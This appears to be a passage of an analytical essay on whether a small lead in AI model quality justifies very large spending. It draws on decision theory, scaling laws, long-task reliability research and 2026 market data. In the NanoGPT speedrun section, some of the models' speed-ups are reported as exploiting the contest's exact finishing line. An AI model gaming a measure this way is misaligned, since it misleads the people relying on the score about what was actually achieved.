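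Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for accepting the gamble instead. Fanaticism is his name for the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain benefit. In his opening example, a donor can spend $2,000 on preventing malaria, which is certain to save a life, or on research with a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. A fanatic chooses the research even if the chance is one in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were no more likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a million than on evidence with a rate of one in a hundred.

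He also makes arguments that do not assume expected-value theory. One starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every outcome is, say, ten times as valuable. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that at some point a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value.

Another argument uses events that nobody can affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide from an online textbook on utilitarianism, contains a version that works with simple numbers. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 101. On a distant planet, beyond the donor's influence, there is a 1% chance that nobody survives and a 0.99% chance of each number of survivors from 1 to 100. Suppose also that the donor's gamble succeeds exactly when nobody on the planet survives. Counting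 both places, the possible totals are:

| Donor's choice | Total of 1 | Each total from 2 to 100 | Total of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life for certain | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Take the gamble | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble is better, since the only difference is a slightly higher chance of the best total and a slightly lower chance of the worst. If the distant planet should not affect the donor's decision, the gamble must also be better without it. The same argument applies to any probability of success, however small, if the numbers are large enough.

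Wilkinson's version replaces the planet with ancient Egypt, then adds a case about the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. A donor who rejects fanaticism may have to choose the gamble while uncertain about what happened there. This choice seems irrational because the donor already knows that learning the truth, whatever it was, would remove the reason for making it.

The guide also has a strong reply. It shows that, in games with infinitely many outcomes, the principle that unaffected places don't matter conflicts with the principle that a better chance of a better result is better. In its example, two St Petersburg games pay in happy lives, and two others pay one life less at every step. The two principles together imply that the second pair is worse. But the coin flips can be linked so that both pairs always give the same total, and then neither pair can be worse.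 At least one of these attractive principles must therefore fail somewhere, so arguments that rely on both are less secure than they look.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism about *moral* value. He says it would be rational to break the scale principle when the payoffs are in dollars, because someone's first dollar can be far more useful than their hundredth. He also concedes that there seems to be good reason to reject fanatical gambles when they affect only how one's own life goes. So even a leading defence of fanaticism gives a company no reason to pay an unlimited sum for a small chance of enormous profits.

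### Ignoring very small probabilities

That concession was a response to Bradley Monton. His *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people who follow the rule in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Gambles chosen for their expected value pay off on average if a person repeats them often enough, but a human life is too short for that. Monton concludes that a decision-maker should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli.

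The difficulty is defining a single outcome, since almost anything is improbable when described in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life might have a probability of one half, but each exact way of living them has a probability near zero, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* offers a defence of the method against objections by Beckstead and Thomas, who themselves suggest ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. But any cut-off leads to strange choices near it. If the threshold is one in 100,000, then creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below that is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of discounting either gives fanatical verdicts itself or produces circular preferences.

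One in 100,000 is 0.001 of a percentage point, the same as the smaller change in the $5 trillion example. A lab that rounded such changes down to zero would ignore every minor improvement, even though 10,000 of them could together raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. Discounting tiny probabilities may be a good defence against muggers, but it's a poor way to judge one step in a long programme. The lab should instead estimate what all the steps are worth together.

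Someone who wants to spend heavily on AI has a simpler reply: the probabilities are not tiny. People who worry about AI's dangers have said the same to critics who compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. The paper's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and people reason about chances like that all the time. Thornley (2026) similarly argues that one person working on safety has a real chance of making a difference, because AI development is still fluid and a few institutions control most of it.

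A commenter on the Forum essay objected that it defended the wrong probability. Critics who compare arguments about the very long-term future to Pascal's wager are referring to the tiny chance of a future with a vast population, not the chance of extinction. People could make a similar mistake about leads. There may be a good chance that somebody builds AGI, and one of five front-runners may have a 20% chance of being first, but neither figure measures how much a three-month lead would change the result. It might change it a lot in a close race and hardly at all if several labs build AGI at about the same time.

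*On expected utility, part 2* recommends treating a small probability as a chain of larger ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a few months will decide the race, a 10% chance that this improvement provides those months, and a 10% chance that the winner can keep the prize. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance. The numbers are still guesses, but there can be evidence for or against each of them, unlike the mugger's claim in Pascal's mugging.

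### Rival bets and catastrophic losses

The standard objection to Pascal's wager is that many religions promise eternal rewards to their own followers, and the wager gives no reason to choose Christianity over the others. There might also be a god who rewards atheists. The same objection applies to any enormous prize. If a tiny chance of controlling the future justifies any spending on a slightly better language model, it also justifies any spending on a rival lab, on an untried method that might overtake language models, or on preventing a pandemic that would end the race. A lab with a limited budget still has to choose among them.

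Writers on AI have used Pascal's reasoning to reach different conclusions. Stuart (2025) argues in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make* that societies should prepare for AI by changing education and labour markets, because the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm of being unprepared. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* presents the argument that advanced AI should not be built at all, because no finite gain can outweigh a plausible infinite loss.

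A lab could reply that its bet is better than the rival ones because it has working models and paying customers, while there is no evidence for the god who rewards atheists. That is a good answer if the prizes are finite, because a decision-maker can then compare probabilities, payoffs and costs. If the prizes are infinite, every bet with any chance of winning has the same infinite expected value, so the better evidence makes no difference.

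The second problem is that AI could turn out very badly, and the formula has no term for that. A fuller version would be:

value of a lead = (change in the probability of winning × prize) − (change in the probability of catastrophe × loss)

In the example above, a gain of 0.1 percentage point in the chance of winning $5 trillion was worth $5 billion. Suppose that hurrying to get the lead also adds 0.01 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the lead is worth minus $5 billion. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that a calculation that includes small chances of large gains should also include small chances of large losses. If both the prize and the loss have no limit, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

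The lab would bear only part of that loss, so the lead might still be worth pursuing for the lab itself. Some lab leaders would also argue that their lead reduces the expected loss, because a catastrophe is less likely with a careful lab in front than with a careless one. That could be true, but it depends on how particular labs behave, and the size of the prize is no evidence for it.

### A bet that can ruin the bettor

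A bet can be favourable and still be a mistake if it puts too much at risk. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet to make it grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets:

share of wealth to stake = *p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

Here *p* is the probability of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, *b* is 1 and Kelly's rule is to stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of one's wealth, on each toss.

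A gambler who maximises expected value would stake everything on every toss, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. Starting with $100, the gambler's expected wealth after ten tosses is $619, but that average comes from a 0.6% chance of having $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The Kelly gambler, with six wins and four losses, ends with about $122 and can keep playing. In a comment on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism*, Richard Kennaway cites Kelly betting as one of the mathematical arguments against fanaticism, along with the now standard bad example of someone who risks everything for a chance at an enormous gain and loses.

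Under Kelly's formula, the stake can never exceed *p*, however big the payoff. If Sergey's 2% were right, a Kelly investor would put at most 2% of their wealth into the chosen lab, even if the prize were a thousand times the world economy. Sergey makes the point informally by asking readers how much of their own money they would put on such a bet, and whether they would hold on when progress seemed to slow. Sam Altman's condition that OpenAI must be able to pay its bills is a similar limit.

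Kelly's rule is for bets that a gambler can repeat and make any size. Building a frontier model is not much like that, and a lab that stakes too little may drop out of the race. Not everyone wants what the rule maximises, either. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that over a long series of moral decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. Wilkinson makes a similar point about the world as a whole. Many people's decisions affect it, so one person's gains can offset another's losses.

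Shareholders are in a similar position. An investor with a small part of their savings in each of a hundred companies can let one of them gamble everything if the bet is favourable. That company's employees and lenders have more to lose. But diversification works only if the bets don't all fail together. Money in five rival AI labs is less diversified than it looks, because a general disappointment with AI would hurt all five. No portfolio protects anyone against a catastrophe that affects the whole world.

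## How much a small gain in model quality changes what a model can do

Premise 1 was that small gains in a model's quality greatly change what it can do. The evidence seems to conflict. As labs spend more on training, each further improvement in prediction costs much more than the one before. But a tiny improvement in how reliably a model performs each step can let it complete several times as many steps of a long task.

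### What more computing power buys

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as a lab uses more computing power. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. A sets the size of the avoidable loss, the part above L0, and α (alpha) sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

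Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take A as 1,070, α as 0.155 and L0 as 1.7, and assume that a dollar buys 10^17 operations. Those values give the following losses:

| Spending on training | Loss | Fall in loss from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.29 | 0.255 |
| $1 million | 1.99 | 0.125 |
| $100 million | 1.84 | 0.061 |
| $10 billion | 1.77 | 0.030 |

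Every tenfold increase in spending removes 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each increase removes less than the one before. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 16.5% to 17.0%, compared with 18.3% for a perfect model.

Benchmark scores can follow a similar curve. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a billion dollars would raise the share to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. But the best results at the time already exceeded all these figures, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

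Gundlach and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to the best ones. They compare a leader that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader pulls away at first, but then its extra spending starts to improve its model very little, while the meek developer still gains a lot from better chips and algorithms. With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, even though the leader is by then spending around 340,000 times as much.

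The most doubtful assumption is that both developers get the same algorithms. A lab that keeps its discoveries secret could stay ahead for longer. The timing also depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The argument applies to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Labs now produce many of their gains in these ways.

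Gundlach and colleagues' market data are also mixed. On a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed steady or growing.

The labs in this dispute are also much closer together than the leader and the meek developer. By the same formula, a lab that spends $500 million on training ends up only about 0.011 behind one that spends $1 billion. Whether that gap matters depends on what a user does with the model. Gundlach and colleagues found a hint that it might, since the leader's advantage lasted longer when they assumed that a task needs several correct answers in a row.

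### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose that a model performs each step of a task correctly with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If every step of a task must succeed and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy the length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. But raising accuracy from 50% to 52% extends it only from one step to 1.06.

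In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. To test this, they designed a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they named a word and asked the model to look up its number and add it to a running total.

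All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went considerably longer than smaller ones before making a mistake.

The models also became less accurate as they went along, so the formula was too optimistic in treating p as constant. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's own mistakes led it to make more. To test this, they edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, and found that the more errors they planted, the worse the model did on turn 100. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering did, at least for the models in that test.

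They then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step was equally reliable, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, let GPT-5 add five times as many numbers.

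This is good evidence that premise 1 can be true. But the task is artificial, and a spreadsheet would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### When someone can fix the mistakes

Most work tolerates some mistakes if someone notices them. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. It can then go about 690 steps before its chance of having made a lasting error reaches 50%, as far as a model that is right 99.9% of the time and fixes nothing. If it fixes 95% of its errors, it can go twice as far.

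Small gains in checking are therefore as powerful as small gains in accuracy. But a lab can improve checking without a better model, by using software tests, human reviewers or extra copies of the same model to catch errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

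Their system asked for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discarded replies that were badly formatted or showed other signs of trouble. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the probability of choosing the right one is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million. The whole solution then has roughly a 99% chance of containing no errors. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that did not reason before answering.

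The method works only if someone can divide the task into steps in advance and the right answer to each step is more common than any wrong one. Voting on a large piece of work is much less effective. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on the total of a long sum, models could complete only slightly longer sums. Where the method does work, though, a lab with a slightly worse model can make up for its lower reliability by paying to run it more often.

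For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read 63 transcripts of models working on realistic software tasks. The transcripts suggested that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action, though they still struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback.

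The same data show how far real tasks depart from the simple formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, first proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the length of task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth.

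In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as a task continues. This makes models better at very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, but worse at very short ones. It also makes their reliability harder to predict. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on how long a task a model can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that much useful work requires that level of reliability.

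Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish that a model's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose a model has a high but constant failure rate on some kinds of task and a low, constant one on others. Nearly all of its successes on long tasks will be on the easier kind, so the overall curve flattens as if the model became more reliable as it worked. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested and comparing accuracy on the same early steps. Average accuracy on those steps fell in all four. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. The same step is apparently harder in a longer task, so accuracy on short questions is a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete.

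### What newer models did

Some releases have brought large gains in what models can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated to do the same for twelve-hour tasks. Cotra had predicted that models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and soon thought that much too low. The twelve-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had completed most of METR's tasks and few long ones remained to test it on.

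The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI systems real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client who tried both Anthropic models on a hundred such projects could expect about twenty more acceptable results from Fable 5.2.

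ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

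The adapted setup added almost 30 points to Astra's score without any change to the model. On the standard setup, Astra and Fable 5.2 were less than nine points apart. At least on this test, the software around the model made more difference than which lab's model was used.

### Whether those gains were small

Premise 1 requires a small improvement in the model to have caused a big rise in scores, and that causal link is hard to establish.

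The step formula shows how small gains in accuracy could have produced large gains on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose that every freelance project had a hundred steps and that one mistake spoiled it. A score of 2.5% would then require 96.4% accuracy per step, 21% would require 98.5%, and 41.3% would require 99.1%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step would have almost doubled the success rate between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. But nobody has counted the steps in these projects, and models may have failed many projects because they couldn't do some part at all.

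The scoring rule also matters because it counts a project only if the work is at least as good as a professional's. A slight improvement that lifts the work past that standard turns a failure into a success, even though a client willing to fix a few flaws might have noticed little difference.

The underlying improvement was probably not small by the labs' own measure either, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in 2026. A much better test result after a large improvement does not show that a slight improvement would have been enough.

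Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that "small" has a clear meaning when applied to gains in model quality. If one student gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. Lewis argues that AI benchmarks have the same limitation.

His main example is METR's time horizon. He finds that each gain of six percentage points on METR's tasks roughly doubles the horizon, so steady progress in scores looks explosive when measured in minutes. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. Measured in scores, it would be a gain of about eight percentage points.

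Lewis suggests that the time horizon grows so fast partly because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside testers on tasks from their daily work, but that doesn't make them ten times as capable. A model could therefore double its time horizon with only a moderate gain in ability.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that a moderate recent rise on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI brought a large increase in the AI research labour that models could supply. That would be the effect premise 1 describes, and Davidson's judgement may be the most direct support for it. But capability indexes have no natural unit, so whether the rise was "moderate" depends on Epoch's choice of scale.

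Small differences in quality matter most in direct contests. The best chess programs never lose to people, mainly because they don't make clear mistakes, and Lewis points out that never losing doesn't have to mean they are thousands of times better at chess. Gundlach and colleagues also make an exception for competition, since an opponent can look for the situations that a slightly weaker model has not mastered. A small lead could therefore be worth more in cyber-attack and defence, for example, than in answering customers' emails, which, like most tasks, involves no opponent.

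### Putting a price on ability

One way to avoid the problem of scales is to measure ability in money. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" for tasks in which more effort gives a better result. Evaluators plot the improvement that people achieve for each amount spent, then do the same for an AI system, counting the cost of both the model and its experiments. The AI system usually makes quick progress at first and then stalls. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up and above which they give better value than the AI system.

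METR estimated the labour behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, worth roughly $2,500.

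The researchers then gave AI systems up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's, because some of the changes exploited the exact finishing line.

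Using a model saves money when it stops before reaching its horizon. If it achieves a 1% improvement for $1,000 and people would charge $2,500 for the same improvement, it saves $1,500. At a horizon of $3,300, people would do equally well on the same budget, so using the model saves nothing, and the $3,300 is not a measure of what the model is worth.

The results also depend on the estimate for human labour. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizons would fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8, which reverses their order. If it cost them $10,000, the horizons would be $9,400 and $14,400. The measure stops working once AI gives better value than people at every budget, which may not be far off for some tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check, largely because of its results on a version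 of the same contest.

Researchers can also estimate a better model's value from the working time it saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the newer model saved about $540 of a researcher's time. That is a large gain for one day's work, and it would add up to a great deal of money across thousands of researchers. But the study was a pilot on a single task, and it did not test work that is harder to measure than a program's speed.

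### Better scores and useful work

Post-training works best on tasks with checkable results, so scores on those tasks may improve faster than general usefulness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

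Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch needed done. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models can still be useful, since an employee can correct a draft. But a company that hoped to replace the employee would have gained nothing yet from the latest few points on the index.

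For other tasks, the models may already be better than necessary. Raffel compares them with airliners, which became faster and larger for decades until the Boeing 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the Atlantic crossing time was not worth the extra cost and noise, and airliners still look much like the 747. Raffel also describes a programmer who asked the model Fable to fix a small flaw in a web page. Fable built an elaborate system for running the page and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

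The value of a small gain therefore depends on the task. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with scientific discovery, where even a rare success can be enormously valuable. A slightly better model is worth most to someone whose task the cheaper model can't quite do, while someone who wants a taco recipe, to use Raffel's example, won't notice the difference.

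## What a small lead earns in the market

A lab can build a better model and still collect little of the extra value. According to Premise 2, however, the better model captures a disproportionate share. Economists know one way this can happen, and Anthropic's accounts and data on business spending now allow a partial test.

### How a small edge earns a large reward

Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people couldn't name the runner-up. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses the race to illustrate what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small difference in ability brings a large difference in income.

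How much a small lead earns depends on how many customers the seller can reach. If a plumber sees 500 customers a year and his work is worth $1 more to each than a rival's, he can earn at most $500 more. The owner of a program worth $1 more a year to each of a billion users can earn $1 billion more. American wages fit this pattern. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

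The effect also requires that buyers can't easily substitute quantity for quality. A group of slower sprinters, however large, can't replace Usain Bolt. But if a buyer can get the same result by running a cheap model three times, the owner of a better model can't charge much more than three times the cheap model's price per run, regardless of how many customers there are.

Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both conditions. One researcher's improvement can reach everyone who uses a model, and ChatGPT has had almost a billion users. Hiring more people is a poor substitute for hiring a star because labs have only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a lab can run ten at a time. It might learn something from two of the ten if a very good researcher chooses them, and from three if a star does. A second very good researcher would mostly find the same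 two. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the stars earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs and over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher.

A company that expected only to sell a good product, rather than win an enormous prize, could still justify paying a researcher $100 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). If a quarter of that went on research, a researcher whose judgement made that computing 1% more productive would be worth $100 million a year. Meta reportedly offered packages of about that size to researchers at OpenAI.

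Epoch AI treats the race to automate human labour as a separate factor that raises pay further. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Nine-figure pay is therefore weak evidence of how much executives think automating labour would be worth. It is also weak evidence that these researchers are a hundred times better than anyone else.

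### How far models resemble superstars

A model has less reach than a song because every answer uses chips and electricity, while playing a song once more costs almost nothing. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for selling its shares to the public shows that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, about 55% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had sometimes wanted more computing capacity than its suppliers would provide. A leader that can't serve everyone leaves customers for its rivals, even if every customer would prefer the leader's model.

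Running a weaker model many times and taking a vote on its answers can make up for its weakness on some tasks but not on others. A better model should therefore earn the largest premium on work that a buyer can't break into small steps or check cheaply.

### What the leading labs earn

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Revenue also grew faster than computing costs, rising from less than 70 cents for each dollar spent on computing at the end of 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

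Better models must explain much of this, since few companies would have paid so much for the models of 2024. But any lab could have gained by reaching that level of capability, so measuring what the lead itself earns requires comparing the leader with its closest rival.

Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, publishes the most useful figures. It tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American companies, all of them its own customers, so they may not be typical. In April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October the shares were 44.8% and 40.6% (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Anthropic had doubled its lead, but OpenAI had also gained more than eight percentage points in six months. If nearly all the business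 in this market went to the leader, OpenAI should have been losing customers.

A customer count gives a $20 subscription the same weight as a $20 million contract, so it can show a different trend from spending. In August, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending. In the same month, Anthropic slightly widened its lead in the number of customers, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

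Many businesses pay both companies. The two October shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is about half of the businesses that bought AI. An earlier Ramp update, Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different tools, or that companies might be trying a second supplier before settling on one. So far the overlap has grown, which favours the first explanation. A business with both accounts can move work to the better model the day it comes out, and move it back a month later.

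### The premium for the best model

Businesses pay more for models near the frontier. In September 2026, the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI took 67.7% of the spending that Ramp tracked, but at about the same time they processed only 45% of the tokens. These figures imply that a token from a top model cost, on average, around two and a half times as much as one from other models.

That is a substantial premium, but several models from two rival labs share it, so it reflects the value of being near the front more than the value of being first.

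Claude Fable 5 comes closer to a test of that. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, it was the company's most powerful model and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Two months later it made up 11% of business spending with Anthropic, and its share had stopped growing, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). A breakdown for July that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog puts Fable 5 at 8% and the older Opus 4.8 at 28%. Companies told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all their staff because they found them good enough.

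Price may not be the only reason. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that some customers also objected to Anthropic's terms for retaining data from Fable. Still, most of Anthropic's customers could have used its best model but chose to spend most of their money on something else.

### Quality, product and habit

Ideally, an economist would secretly improve one lab's model, leave its price, brand and software alone, and count how many customers switched. Ramp's figures can't separate the effect of model quality from those of price, brand and software, because all four change together.

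The third quarter of 2026 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what a small lead earns. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but its growth rate fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47%. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that the practical quality of its models fell for a while relative to rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If that is right, a modest change in relative quality cost Anthropic billions of dollars in three months. But Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer, and growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted anyway.

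Factors other than model quality clearly affect sales too. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, slightly more than it spent on its staff. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026), 4% of businesses were paying Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, in July. The share rose to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes the rise to the company's coding tool, a popular consumer agent and a large supply of computing power, none of which requires having the best model.

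The customers who care most about quality are also a small group. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. The typical firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and programming is long, error-prone work in which a small gain in reliability helps a lot. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects those teams to prefer cheaper and faster models. As AI spreads beyond programmers, the average customer may be willing to pay less for the best model.

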